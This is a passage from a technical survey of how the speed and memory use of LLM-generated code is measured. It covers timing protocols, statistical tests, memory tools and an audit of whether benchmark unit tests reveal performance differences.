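Instruction counts were hundreds of times more stable than execution times, and over a thousand times more stable on HumanEval and MBPP. Dropping the extreme values understates the raw noise, but that can't explain a gap this large.

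Whether a count can replace a time is less clear. Peng and colleagues start from a textbook equation:

CPU time = instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle.

Cycles per instruction depend on the program as well as the machine. This undercuts their argument that the last two factors depend on the machine, so that on any one machine the program with more instructions is slower. A processor may complete several instructions in one cycle when their data is in the cache, and wait hundreds of cycles when it must fetch data from main memory. If two programs each execute 3 billion instructions on a 3 GHz processor, one that averages 0.5 cycles per instruction takes half a second, while one that reads from scattered memory locations and averages 2 takes two seconds.

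The high correlations don't rule this out. Across very different programs, a correlation near 1 mostly reflects that programs with far more instructions take far longer to run. It is weak evidence that a solution with 10% fewer instructions than another solution to the same problem is faster.

Like CPU time, instruction counts exclude time spent waiting and don't reflect the time saved by running work in parallel. A program that divides 4 billion instructions evenly among four cores can finish in about a quarter of the time, but its count stays at 4 billion or rises slightly. Rua and colleagues found that the fastest solutions to the demanding Benchmarks Game tasks often drew more power, for example because they used both of the machine's cores. They chose to time programs on real hardware and control the noise.

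Counts are most convincing for comparing programs that use a single core, rarely wait and access memory in similar ways. Many short Python exercises fit that description.

### Where the clock starts and stops

PIE ran its C++ programs in a simulator but measured its Python programs with an ordinary timing program. *FasterPy* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a study of using language models to speed up Python code, found a systematic error in that timing program. It started a new process for every solution and read the clock before the process started and after it finished, so each measurement included Python's start-up time and the communication between processes.

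Their replacement keeps one process running and executes every solution inside it, reading the clock just before the solution's first line and just after its last. To compare the two versions, they timed 752 reference solutions three times with each, in a new random order each time, and checked whether the solutions ranked the same way from run to run. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

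tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0. The old version averaged −0.0478 and the new one 0.9805. On average, two runs of the old version agreed on the order of about 48% of pairs, which is no better than chance, and two runs of the new version agreed on about 99%.

Start-up alone may not explain such a bad result. The typical standard deviation of a solution's three timings was 0.173 milliseconds with the old version and 0.092 with the new one, so the noise fell by nearly half. Noise of 0.17 milliseconds can change the order of solutions that differ by microseconds. But the reference solutions averaged about 3 milliseconds, so some of them presumably differed by much more than the noise, and even a poor timer should rank those correctly. The old version, or the way the team matched its results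 between runs, may have had another fault.

Running everything in one process can also distort the timings, because a library loaded by one solution stays in memory and the next solution that needs it starts faster. Wu and colleagues reduce this problem in their main experiments by running each solution four times on each test and discarding the first run.

### A timing protocol, step by step

PerfArena, the system built by Rua and colleagues, times solutions to LeetCode problems as follows.

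1. The team compiles programs in advance and times them one at a time on a dedicated machine. No measurement starts while any processor core is more than 60% busy.
2. For each test input, a small program called a harness calls the solution over and over for 0.45 seconds without recording anything. This warm-up fills the caches and gives just-in-time compilation a chance to finish.
3. The harness goes on calling the solution for another 1.05 seconds and counts the calls. If it completes 420,000 calls, each took 2.5 microseconds.
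4. The team averages the time per call over the test inputs, giving each input a weight equal to the share of the original tests it represents.
5. They repeat the timing seven times and take the mean.
6. When they compare two models' solutions to the same problem in the same language, a difference of less than 1.7% counts as a tie.

Step 3 needs a long window because one call may last only microseconds, too short to time on its own. A compiler may delete a calculation if nothing uses the result, so the harness adds every result to a running checksum.

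The team tripled both the warm-up and the timed window for a sample of solutions to check whether the warm-up was long enough. The typical time per call changed by 0.8%, but in C# it fell by 3.1%, which suggests that just-in-time compilation was still improving the code after the normal warm-up. This error is systematic, but it affects all the C# solutions to some degree, and the ranking of models in C# changed little.

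The protocol differs for the Benchmarks Game tasks, which are complete programs. The team runs each program once to load its files into memory, discards that run, and starts a new process for every timed run. Those times include start-up, but this matters less because the programs run for much longer.

#### Programs that store their answers

The 31 LeetCode solutions mentioned earlier, which stored an answer from one call and reused it in the next, are another case of systematic error. Sixteen were in Java and 13 in C#, two of the three languages in which the harness reused one object for all the calls. Repeating the measurement seven times does not remove the error, because the stored answer distorts all seven timings in the same way.

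Creating a new object for each call fixes most cases, but not those where a solution stores answers outside the object. It slowed the other solutions to the same problems by only about 1%.

### From seven runs to a margin of error

The 1.7% tie margin in step 6 comes from the variation between runs. For the typical LeetCode solution in Rua and colleagues' study, the seven timings had a coefficient of variation of 1.3%. The mean of seven independent timings varies less than a single one, by a factor of the square root of 7, so its standard error is

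1.3% / √7 = 0.49%.

To get a 95% confidence interval, multiply by 2.447:

2.447 × 0.49% = 1.2%.

The multiplier is higher than the large-sample value of 1.96 because seven timings give only a rough estimate of the variation. With this multiplier, the interval extends 1.2% either side of the measured mean. If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the average of an unlimited number of timings. That average would still include any systematic error.

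Comparing two programs involves two uncertain means. Independent errors add as squares, so the margin for the difference is

√(1.2² + 1.2²) = √2 × 1.2% = 1.7%.

A solution that takes 101 microseconds therefore ties with one that takes 100, but one that takes 103 loses to it. Timings for the Benchmarks Game programs varied by 2.8%, so the same calculation gives an interval of 2.6% and a tie margin of 3.7%.

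This method's weakness is that it applies the same 1.7% margin to every LeetCode solution, although half of them vary by more than 1.3% between runs. Two programs that each vary by 5% need a margin of about 6.5%, so some wins between them under the 1.7% rule will be luck. Over hundreds of comparisons, luck should favour both models about equally, making the ranking less precise without biasing it. The real differences are also often large, and for the typical problem and language, the slowest correct solution took 2.1 times as long as the fastest.

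#### Mean, median or minimum

A single interruption can distort the mean of repeated timings. The timings 100, 101, 101, 102 and 150 have a mean of 110.8, a median of 101 and a minimum of 100. Peng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest timings before averaging, which would give 101.3 here.

Chen and Revels (2016), in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments*, argue for using the shortest of the repeated timings. Interruptions can only lengthen a run, so the shortest timing contains the least error if the clock is accurate enough. They also found that timings can cluster around more than one value. The mean or median may then fall near different clusters in different experiments, but the distribution of minimums had a single peak in every case they observed.

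*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) objects that this argument works only if delays are rare and don't depend on what happened before. If a hot processor runs slowly for a whole session, even the shortest run overstates the program's usual execution time. The minimum can also leave out time that the program normally needs. In a language that periodically pauses to free unused memory, the fastest run may be one that avoided a pause.

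### Testing whether one program is faster

A confidence interval of this kind works best when timings follow a bell curve, but real timings often have a long tail of slow runs. The Mann–Whitney U test avoids that assumption by using only the order of the timings. Suppose program A takes 98, 100, 101, 103 and 107 milliseconds in five runs, and program B takes 104, 106, 108, 109 and 112. A is faster in 23 of the 25 possible pairings of an A run with a B run, and B is faster in the other 2, so U, the smaller count, is 2. U would still be 2 if B's slowest run took 500 milliseconds instead of 112.

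The test then calculates how often chance alone would separate the programs at least this well. If A and B were equally fast, each of the 252 ways of assigning five of the ten timings to A would be equally likely. Four of these favour A at least this strongly, and four favour B at least as strongly, so the two-sided p-value is 8/252, or about 0.03. If all of A's runs had been faster than all of B's, it would have been 2/252, or about 0.008, the smallest possible p-value with five runs each. With three runs each, the smallest is 2/20, or 0.1, so even perfect separation could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

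Cliff's delta measures how consistently one program is faster than the other. It is the share of pairs in which A is faster minus the share in which B is faster, here (23 − 2) / 25 = 0.84. A value of 0 means neither has an advantage, and 1 means every run of A was faster than every run of B. Le and colleagues call a delta below 0.147 negligible, below 0.33 small, below 0.474 medium, and anything higher large.

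In one Mercury task, the solution labelled as faster merely rearranges some conditions. Thirty runs of each version gave a p-value of 0.18 and an effect size of 0.1. This is not good evidence of a difference in speed, so the label probably came from noise.

Delta can be large even when the saving in time is small. If a program is 0.1% faster in every run, its delta is 1, so a study should also report the ratio of the two times. The thresholds matter less than they seem to, because a negligible effect can't be significant with 30 runs of each program and the one-sided test that Le and colleagues use. Under those conditions, significance at the 0.05 level requires a delta of about 0.25 or more.

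Running many statistical tests produces false alarms. Among 1,000 tasks in which both solutions are equally fast, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would flag about 50 as different in speed by chance. Rua and colleagues guard against this with Holm's correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are more tests.

#### The order of the runs

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If a processor slows as it heats up, and a researcher times A five times and then B five times, the timings might rise steadily from 100 to 109 milliseconds. Every run of B would then be slower than every run of A, giving a p-value of 0.008 and a delta of 1, even if A and B were the same program.

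*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* recommends mixing the runs of different programs, either by putting all the runs in random order or by dividing them into blocks that each contain one run of every program. The paper argues that a machine has too many hidden states for anyone to reliably estimate how long one program takes by itself. But if two programs run under similar conditions, taking the difference between their times cancels much of the shared disturbance. The paper proves that, with enough runs, this approach identifies the fastest program.

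### How many runs are enough

Le and colleagues report that EffiBench and Mercury time each program once, EvalPerf five times and ENAMEL six, and they recommend at least 30 runs. The table shows the 95% confidence interval that each number of runs would give with the 1.3% noise on PerfArena's machine and with the 5.65% that COFFE reports for HumanEval solutions.

| Runs | Used by | Interval if timings vary by 1.3% | Interval if timings vary by 5.65% |
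|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EffiBench, Mercury | unknown | unknown |
| 5 | EvalPerf | ±1.6% | ±7.0% |
| 6 | ENAMEL | ±1.4% | ±5.9% |
| 7 | PerfArena | ±1.2% | ±5.2% |
| 30 | Le and colleagues | ±0.5% | ±2.1% |

A single run can't show how much results vary between runs, so a reader can't tell whether a 5% difference is real or noise. Among repeated measurements, the number of runs is a poor guide to precision because precision also depends on that variation. EvalPerf counts instructions, and if its counts are as stable as COFFE's, five runs give an interval of less than 0.01%. Using a quiet machine can also improve precision more than adding runs, since seven runs at 1.3% variation are more precise than 30 at 5.65%.

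The number of runs a study needs depends on the noise and on the smallest difference it is meant to detect. A few runs can confirm that one program takes twice as long as another, but detecting a 1% difference with 5.65% variation would take several hundred runs of each program. Thirty runs is a sensible convention, which Le and colleagues take from Arcuri and Briand's *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (2011). That guide deals with algorithms that make random choices and so give different results each time, which is a different problem from timing a fixed program on a noisy machine.

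### More timings or more programs

Timing one program 30 times gives a precise estimate of that program's speed, but it doesn't show how fast the model's next program for the same problem would be. To learn how fast the model's programs for that problem usually are, a researcher has to sample several and time each one.

In COFFE, Peng and colleagues sampled 20 programs per problem from both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o and ran them on the original HumanEval and MBPP tests. Instruction counts for the same problem varied by about 19% between Llama 3.1's programs and by 21% between GPT-4o's. The variation was greater on harder inputs.

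Take a variation of 20% between programs and 1.3% between timings. If a researcher times one program seven times, the standard error for the model's average time on that problem is

√(20² + 1.3²/7) = 20.0%.

With one timing each of seven different programs, it is

√((20² + 1.3²)/7) = 7.6%.

Timing the single program 700 times would still leave the error at 20.0%. Extra timings can't replace extra programs.

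Rua and colleagues collected one program per model for each problem and language, and 11 of their 13 models generated output partly at random. They acknowledge that generating the programs again could change some results. Each ranking covers up to 99 problems per language, so some of this variation averages out, but they didn't measure how much remains.

Sampling more programs has limits too, because a benchmark contains only some of the problems that users might pose. Zhou and colleagues studied this for pass rates, not execution times. They asked each model for five programs per problem, on 99 problems. If N is the number of problems and R the number of programs per problem, the variance of a model's average pass rate is

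(variance between problems + variance within a problem / R) / N.

Increasing R shrinks only the second term, which was already small. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. Even with unlimited programs per problem, the confidence interval for the typical model would have been only 14% narrower than with one. Adding problems would have narrowed it more. This applies to conclusions about new problems, because differences between problems aren't a source of error in conclusions about those 99 alone.

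The balance may be different for execution time, since two programs that both pass can differ greatly in speed. It also depends on the randomness of the models' output, which Zhou and colleagues set fairly low. But problems matter for timing comparisons too, as the Benchmarks Game results show. When Rua and colleagues treated each combination of problem and language as independent, 33 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly in speed. But a model that uses a good algorithm in Java may well use it in C# too, so those results aren't really independent. When they instead treated each of the ten problems as a unit, only 21 pairs differed significantly.

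For the LeetCode problems, Rua and colleagues spent about 40 hours and $105 generating code, and 246 hours checking and measuring it. Timing seven programs once each would take roughly as long as timing one program seven times, but it would raise the cost of generation to about $740.

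## How memory use is measured

Two tools can report very different memory use for the same run of a program. One may count only the data that the program created, while the other also counts the Python interpreter. A memory figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know which tool produced it.

### What each tool counts

The *tracemalloc* module in Python's standard library records the blocks of memory that Python allocates after tracing starts. Its documentation includes a program that stores the numbers from 0 to 99,999 in a list and then adds them up. The traced memory peaks at 3,592,984 bytes, and only 664 bytes are still in use after the sum. The peak is about the size of the list and its numbers. In the usual 64-bit version of Python, each number takes 28 bytes and the list needs another 8 to point to it, which makes about 3.6 million bytes for 100,000 numbers.

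This figure leaves out most of the interpreter's own memory and anything allocated before tracing began. If a program uses a library written in C, tracemalloc may also miss the memory that the library manages for itself. Loading modules takes memory too, so the figure depends on whether tracing starts before or after they load. In another example from the documentation, module code accounted for 4,855 KiB, more than the whole list of 100,000 numbers. Tracing also slows the program and uses memory itself, more so if the user asks for the chain of function calls behind each allocation.

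The operating system records a broader figure, the maximum resident set size, which is the most physical memory the process occupied at any moment. It includes the interpreter, loaded libraries, the test harness and the input data. It works for any language, so it suits Rua and colleagues, who measure seven languages. It excludes memory that a program requests but never uses, because the system normally assigns physical memory only on first use.

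Sampling means measuring a process's memory use at short intervals, which gives a curve over time as well as a peak. Huang and colleagues traced memory for EffiBench with an existing Python package, memory_profiler. Qing and colleagues built their own sampler for EffiBench-X, which takes a reading every 0.1 milliseconds. A sampler can miss a peak that is shorter than the interval between readings. If a peak lasts 30 milliseconds and the readings are 100 milliseconds apart, the sampler has a 70% chance of missing it.

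| Tool | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| tracemalloc | Memory that Python allocates after tracing starts | The interpreter, and some memory used by C libraries |
| Maximum resident set size | All physical memory the process occupies | Memory requested but never touched |
| Sampling of process memory | The same, at each reading | Peaks between readings |

Both tracemalloc's peak and the maximum resident set size record the highest memory use so far, and neither drops when memory use falls. If a researcher runs two solutions in one process, the reading for the second can therefore be the first one's peak. With tracemalloc, the researcher can reset the peak between solutions. In the documentation's example, a second sum over only 1,000 numbers peaks at 29,704 bytes after a reset, but without the reset the reading would have stayed at 3,592,984 bytes. For the maximum resident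 set size, the simplest fix is to run each solution in a new process. The single long-running process that made FasterPy's timings more consistent would therefore be a poor way to measure maximum resident set size.

#### Why time and memory get separate runs

A benchmark that used tracemalloc would need a separate pass for memory, like PerfArena's. The tool does extra work on each allocation, so it slows down a program that creates millions of small objects more than one that creates a few large ones. Repeating the timing wouldn't remove this systematic error.

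The precaution probably matters less for the maximum resident set size, since the operating system records it whether or not anyone reads it. Qing and colleagues measure time and memory in the same run. They assign each running program to its own physical processor cores so that the benchmark's programs don't compete with one another for a core.

### Peak memory and the memory integral

Huang and colleagues report both peak memory and the memory integral, under the names max memory usage and total memory usage. Qing and colleagues define the integral as

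memory integral = ∫ M(t) dt,

where M(t) is the memory in use at time t and the integral runs from the start of the program to its end. On a graph of memory against time, it is the area under the curve. With a sampler, a researcher can approximate it by multiplying each reading by the time until the next one and adding up the results.

Peak memory use and memory use integrated over time can rank two programs differently. A program that holds 100 MB for two seconds has an integral of 200 MB-seconds. One that holds 150 MB for one second has a higher peak but a lower integral, 150 MB-seconds.

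The two versions of `pairs_sum_to_zero` differ far more. Suppose that on a list of 100,000 numbers, the pair-by-pair program holds 14 MB for 300 seconds and the hash-set program holds 18 MB for 0.02 seconds. The pair-by-pair program has the lower peak, but its integral is 4,200 MB-seconds, compared with 0.36 for the hash-set program. Only the pair-by-pair program would run on a device with 16 MB free. On a shared server, the hash-set program would interfere less with other programs because it frees its memory almost at once.

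A high integral of memory use over time may be due more to long running time than to high memory use. Huang and colleagues tested StarCoder2-15B, an open model, in 2024. On average, its programs took 2.59 times as long as the reference solutions and had 1.71 times the peak memory. Multiplying the two gives 4.4, close to the ratio of 4.83 that the team measured for the integral. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the excess came from running time.

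The overlap between time and the integral is even clearer in EffiBench-X. For each problem, Qing and colleagues score time, peak memory and the integral separately. They divide the expert solution's figure by that of the model's program, cap the result at 1 and give failed programs zero. Each of the 26 models had an average integral score within three percentage points of its time score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best peak-memory score, 75.6% against 67.3% for Qwen3-32B, but it trailed Qwen3-32B on the integral by 45.1% to 61.5%. Its time score was also lower, by 47.8% to 62.2%, so the reversal probably reflects slower code. Results for time and the integral may therefore largely duplicate each other, even when a study reports them as separate findings.

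### How the interpreter hides a difference

The Python programs `sum([i * i for i in range(n)])` and `sum(i * i for i in range(n))` both add up the squares of the first n whole numbers. The first stores all the squares in a list before adding them. The second creates each square, adds it to the total and discards it, so it needs almost no memory, however large n is.

For large n, each stored square takes about 40 bytes, 32 for the number and 8 for its place in the list. If the interpreter occupies 10 MB, the peaks for the whole process are roughly as follows.

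| Numbers (n) | Memory for the list | Whole process, stored list | Whole process, one at a time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 0.001 MB | 10 MB | 10 MB | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 MB | 10.04 MB | 10 MB | 1.004 |
| 100,000 | 4 MB | 14 MB | 10 MB | 1.4 |
| 10 million | 400 MB | 410 MB | 10 MB | 41 |

With 10 numbers, the list may not increase the maximum resident set size at all, because operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and the list can fit in a page that the interpreter already has. With 10 million numbers, the first program needs about 41 times as much memory as the second and would crash on a machine with 256 MB free.

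On small inputs, tracemalloc reveals much more because it leaves out the 10 MB. In the documentation's example, which sums 1,000 numbers, the peak of 29,704 bytes is 37 times the 804 bytes in use afterwards. That is a useful warning about how the program will behave on larger inputs, although nobody running it on 1,000 numbers would notice 30 kilobytes. The maximum resident set size is a better guide to whether a program will fit in a machine's memory, provided the test inputs are as large as those the program will process in use.

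EffiBench-X shows how little peak memory can vary between correct programs. The average memory score of passing programs (the overall score divided by the pass rate) is between 95% and 99% for all 26 models, while the average time score ranges from 44% to 96%. By this measure, the correct programs needed hardly more memory than the experts' most memory-efficient solutions, although many were much slower.

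The interpreter can't be the whole explanation, because C++ doesn't have one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's passing programs scored 93% on peak memory in C++ and 94% in Python. Perhaps most of the problems don't require much data, or the models stored about as much as the experts did. The calculation also makes the models look better, because a program that exceeds the 1,024 MiB limit counts as a failure and, like a timeout, is left out of the average over passing programs. The cap hides any program that uses less memory than the expert's, but that doesn't matter much here.

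### How repeatable the readings are

Peak memory usually varies less between runs than time does. In Rua and colleagues' repeated submissions to LeetCode's judge, the highest memory reading was typically 5% above the lowest, and never more than 7% above it. The highest time reading was typically 26% above the lowest.

They measure each program's peak memory on their own machine only once, to save time. To check whether one reading was enough, they first took five readings of each program that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had written for 20 random LeetCode problems in each language. They then compared each reading with the mean for that program.

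| Language | Median distance of one reading from the mean | Difference that counts as a tie |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| PHP | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| JavaScript | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Python | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| C++ | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Java | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| C# | 0.2% | 9.8% |

Typical readings in Java and C# varied as little as those in JavaScript, but the outliers were larger. The range that covered 95% of readings was 5.7% either side of the mean for Java, 7% for C#, and at most 2% for the other languages. The team multiplied these ranges by √2 to get the tie margins, as they did for time, which gave a margin of 8.1% for Java.

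Garbage collection may explain the outliers. The Java and C# runtimes periodically free memory that a program no longer uses, so peak memory use depends on how much unused memory builds up before they do. JavaScript and TypeScript also use garbage collection, but their readings were steadier, so the details of each runtime must also matter.

The check covered one model's programs for LeetCode problems, but the team applied the same margins to the much heavier Benchmarks Game programs. Readings may vary by a different percentage when most of a program's memory holds data instead of the language's runtime. Repeatable readings can also make the measurement seem more sensitive than it is, because a process that consists mostly of the runtime will give nearly the same reading on every run and for every solution.

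### Are models bad at saving memory?

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. Rua and colleagues found no significant difference in peak memory between any two of their 13 models on the LeetCode problems in PerfArena. Each model won between 49% and 51% of its head-to-head memory comparisons, although the models did differ in speed on the same problems. The benchmark *BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models and found them especially weak at reducing memory use.

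BEST has 440 programming tasks, and the dataset hosted on Hugging Face has versions for C++ and Python. Each task has subtasks that differ in difficulty and resource limits. For each subtask, experts supplied strong solutions that balance speed and memory use differently. The team also introduced dual@k, a score for how well generated code handles both. Measuring time alone favors programs that run faster by using more memory, and a combined score addresses this weakness.

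The two findings can both be true because Rua and colleagues compare models with one another, whereas BEST compares them with limits and expert solutions. If all 13 models stored the squares in a list, every duel would be a tie. Each tie counts as half a win for both models, so every model would score 50%, even though all of them wasted memory.

But the models in EffiBench-X also came close to experts on peak memory, so the form of comparison may not be the full explanation. The choice of reference solutions may also matter. EffiBench-X took its references from solutions that programmers had published or submitted to competition sites, choosing the one with the lowest peak memory. The experts for BEST supplied solutions for several trade-offs between speed and memory, which could set a harder standard for memory.

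#### Instruments and inputs

The maximum resident set size can reveal differences between models when programs use enough memory. Rua and colleagues measured it for the same 13 models on the ten Benchmarks Game tasks, with the same tie margins. Win rates ranged from 43% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 65% for GPT-6 Astra. The models differed significantly in a test of all 13 together, but only 5 of the 78 pairs did, and in all five GPT-6 Astra used less memory than the other model. With ten tasks, the pairwise tests could miss all but large differences.

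The tasks are much heavier than LeetCode's. The team set the input sizes so that a C++ program runs for about a second or more, while one call of a LeetCode solution may last only microseconds. The team explains the LeetCode result by suggesting that the language's runtime may take up most of the memory, which makes differences between solutions too small to distinguish from noise. If a Java process occupies 40 MB before the solution stores anything, then with a tie margin of 8.1%, a solution loses only when it needs over 3 MB more than the other solution, enough for about 800,000 integers in a plain Java array.

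The selection of problems and inputs may have narrowed the differences further. The team chose the 99 LeetCode problems because past submissions varied widely in speed. They then used processor measurements, such as instruction counts and cache misses, to reduce the tests for each problem to between five and eight inputs, always keeping the input that used the most energy. They did not select for memory use at any step, so they may have dropped the input on which a wasteful program would need the most memory.

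A more sensitive tool such as tracemalloc would probably have found more differences between the Python solutions, but most would have been too small to matter on those inputs. The LeetCode result is therefore good evidence that the choice of model made little difference to the memory needed for those runs. It is weak evidence about how much memory the same programs would need on large inputs, because small inputs can hide differences in memory use as well as in time.

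#### Limits

An explicit limit reveals waste only if the inputs are large enough for a wasteful program to exceed it. With 10 million squares, a limit of 256 MB separates the two programs, but both would pass under EffiBench-X's limit of 1,024 MiB. With 10 squares, no limit high enough for Python to start would separate them. So limits can't explain the gap unless the inputs are also large enough. A range of limits, as in BEST, makes it more likely that one falls between the memory use of a frugal solution and that of a wasteful one.

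Limits can also change what a model writes if the prompt mentions them. The prompts in PerfArena specify the problem, the language and the answer format. If nothing in the problem mentions memory, storing all the squares is a reasonable choice.

*AlgoBench* (2026) avoids the interpreter problem by setting targets for how time and memory grow with the input, since a fixed 10 MB doesn't affect the growth rate. The study used new variants of existing programming problems and counted the correct programs that met the time target, then those that also met the memory target. The largest drop between the two counts, 18.7 percentage points, was on variants designed to defeat greedy algorithms, which take whatever looks best at each step. Those variants often require dynamic programming, in which a program stores the answers to smaller versions of the problem and builds on them.

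A dynamic programming solution can be fast and still use far more memory than it needs. Many such programs fill a table row by row, and each row depends only on the one before. For a table of 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, a program that keeps every row stores 100 million values, while one that keeps only two rows stores 20,000 and does the same number of calculations. On variants that changed what the program had to optimise, every program that met the time target also met the memory target. How poorly models score on saving memory may therefore depend on how many of a benchmark's problems can be solved with the same number of calculations but very different amounts of memory.

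## Audits of whether unit-test inputs reveal differences

A benchmark's unit tests supply inputs for timing generated programs. Programmers chose most of those inputs to catch wrong answers, so they tend to be small. To find out whether they also reveal differences in speed, a researcher can time two correct programs, one of which should be faster, and check whether it finishes sooner on those inputs.

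### The case for reusing the tests

Making new inputs is difficult because each one has to obey the rules of the task and have a known correct output. It also has to make a slow program do more work, and a large input doesn't always do that. Liu and colleagues give the example of checking whether a number is prime. A large random number usually has a small divisor, so even a slow program finds one quickly and returns False. The slow program only has to do a full search if the input is a large prime.

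Unit-test inputs avoid this work because they already exist, are valid, and come with expected outputs. They take little compute to run, so a researcher can repeat each measurement many times, and every program has to run on them anyway to pass the correctness filter. All programs get the same inputs, so none can look faster because its inputs were easier.

These advantages matter only if the program that is faster on the test inputs is also faster on production inputs. For a researcher who wants to know how much faster it is, the ratio between the two programs' running times must also stay the same as inputs grow.

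### Fixed costs and crossovers

A simple model shows how this can fail:

time = fixed overhead + cost that grows with n.

Suppose program A compares every pair of items in a list of length n and takes 5 + 0.01n² microseconds. Program B builds a lookup structure and then reads the list once, which takes 25 + 0.1n microseconds. The last column of the table adds 20 milliseconds to both times, as if each measurement included starting the Python interpreter.

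| Items (n) | A (microseconds) | B (microseconds) | A ÷ B | A ÷ B with start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 26 | 0.23 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 105 | 35 | 3.0 | 1.003 |
| 1,000 | 10,005 | 125 | 80 | 1.49 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,005 | 1,025 | 976 | 48.5 |

Programs A and B take the same time at 50 items. Below that, B's set-up takes more time than it saves, so a test with 10 items would show A to be more than four times as fast. That result would be badly wrong for 1,000 items, where B is faster, and repeating the 10-item test would only make the researcher more confident in choosing A.

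Start-up time can't reverse the programs' order, but it can hide the difference between them. At 100 items, B takes a third as long as A, yet with start-up included their measured times differ by only about 0.3%, less than the typical noise on PerfArena's quiet machine.

Liu and colleagues timed each of their correct solutions five times on a desktop computer and found that shorter runs also tended to vary more relative to their length, as measured by the coefficient of variation. Small inputs therefore make the difference between two programs harder to measure, as well as smaller.

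### Three numbers that sum to zero

Le and colleagues use the three-number version of `pairs_sum_to_zero` to illustrate the problem. The ordinary solution checks every triple with three nested loops. The faster one takes each number in turn and goes through the numbers after it, keeping a set of the values that would complete a triple. If the next number is in the set, it returns True. Otherwise, it adds another value to the set.

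If no triple sums to zero, the ordinary solution checks n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and the faster one takes n(n − 1)/2 − 1 inner steps.

| Numbers in the list | Triples checked | Inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 166,167,000 | 499,499 |

An inner step involves a lookup, some arithmetic and usually an insertion into the set, so it may well take longer than adding three numbers. If it takes more than 1.43 times as long, the better algorithm is slower on six numbers, even without counting the time it spends creating a new set for each starting number. On 1,000 numbers, an inner step would have to take 333 times as long for the ordinary solution to be faster.

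No list in the tests is longer than six numbers, and a solution may check fewer than the 20 triples such a list contains because it stops at the first match. In the exercise's six-number example, [2, 4, −5, 3, 9, 7], the numbers 2, −5 and 3 add up to zero. The ordinary solution finds them on its fifth triple and the faster one on its third inner step. A teaching program from Princeton University uses the same three loops as the ordinary solution but counts all the matching triples, so its work depends only on the length of the list. To test a program that stops at the first match, an input must be long and have no match, or at least none near the start.

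Le and colleagues found similar cases in other benchmarks. One EvalPerf task is to count how often each item occurs in a nested list. The ordinary solution can rescan the whole list for each item and the faster one reads it once, but the tests contain only small lists. One EffiBench task is to find the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, and its longest test input has ten characters.

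### An audit of four benchmarks

Le and colleagues audited EffiBench, Mercury, ENAMEL and EvalPerf in July 2026 to find out how common such cases are. They were responding to results in which models' code took about as long as the reference solutions. For example, they cite a comparison by Islam and colleagues (2025) in which the reference solutions to 298 LeetCode tasks averaged 74.16 milliseconds and DeepSeek-V3's programs averaged 75.64. The model's code may really be nearly as fast as the reference solutions, or the inputs may have been too small to show a difference.

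The audit avoids this ambiguity by leaving the models out at first. For each of 1,538 tasks, the team used the benchmark's tests to compare an ordinary solution with one they treated as the benchmark's faster solution. If the test inputs don't reveal a difference between these solutions, they may not reveal one between a good model's code and a poor model's either.

The team ran each solution 30 times on a desktop computer, one task at a time, and stopped any run that lasted more than 300 seconds. They then used a one-sided Mann–Whitney test to check whether the supposedly faster solution was faster, and counted a task as a success if the p-value was below 0.05. From the other 1,444 tasks they drew a sample of 308, spread across the benchmarks, and two team members read each pair of solutions to see whether the changes could plausibly save time.

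| Benchmark | Tasks | Measurably faster | Other tasks read by hand | Plausible improvement among those read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) | 200 | 138 (69%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 (4.3%) | 51 | 34 (67%) |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 (6.7%) | 33 | 18 (55%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 (13.56%) | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Total | 1,538 | 94 (6.11%) | 308 | 209 (68%) |

Only 6.11% of the supposedly faster solutions were measurably faster, and their average gain ranged from 6.6% to 27.1% depending on the benchmark. These gains are modest for changes that often include a better algorithm, as would be expected if fixed overhead took up most of the measured time.

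The reading took about 1,200 person-hours, or nearly four hours per task, and the two readers agreed almost perfectly. Of the 209 plausible improvements, 183 changed the algorithm and 26 changed the data structure, most often by replacing a list with a hash map or set. The other 99 pairs offered no meaningful improvement: 80 only tidied the code, for example by renaming variables or reordering conditions, four replaced hand-written code with an equivalent built-in function, and 15 contained two identical solutions.

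The sample suggests that about 900 to 1,050 of the 1,444 unsuccessful tasks contain a plausible improvement, given a margin of error of five percentage points. Two language models then classified the 1,136 tasks that nobody had read, and found possible improvements in 76% and 74% of them. Small inputs therefore appear to be a common problem, but many of the supposedly faster solutions also contain no change that should make them faster.

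The readers' classification of some tasks is debatable because they assumed that replacing a loop with a built-in function such as `sum` makes no difference to speed. In standard Python, the built-in function runs compiled code and is usually faster. Qiu and colleagues identified 75 problems in ENAMEL on which a better implementation can be much more efficient than a naive one. Only four tasks in the sample involve replacing a loop with a built-in function, so reclassifying them would hardly change the totals.

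A larger uncertainty is that "plausible improvement" is a judgement about code, not a measurement. When the team later generated heavier tests, fewer than half of the 209 solutions were significantly faster. The other improvements may need better inputs to show a difference, or they may not save time.

### What the other 94% includes

Le and colleagues used a one-sided test, so a solution that was slower in all 30 runs would get a p-value close to 1 and be grouped with ties. The test therefore doesn't support their description of the two solutions in each of the 1,444 unsuccessful tasks as statistically indistinguishable. They report that p-values in their benchmark-level comparisons were often close to 1, which suggests that many of the "faster" solutions were slower.

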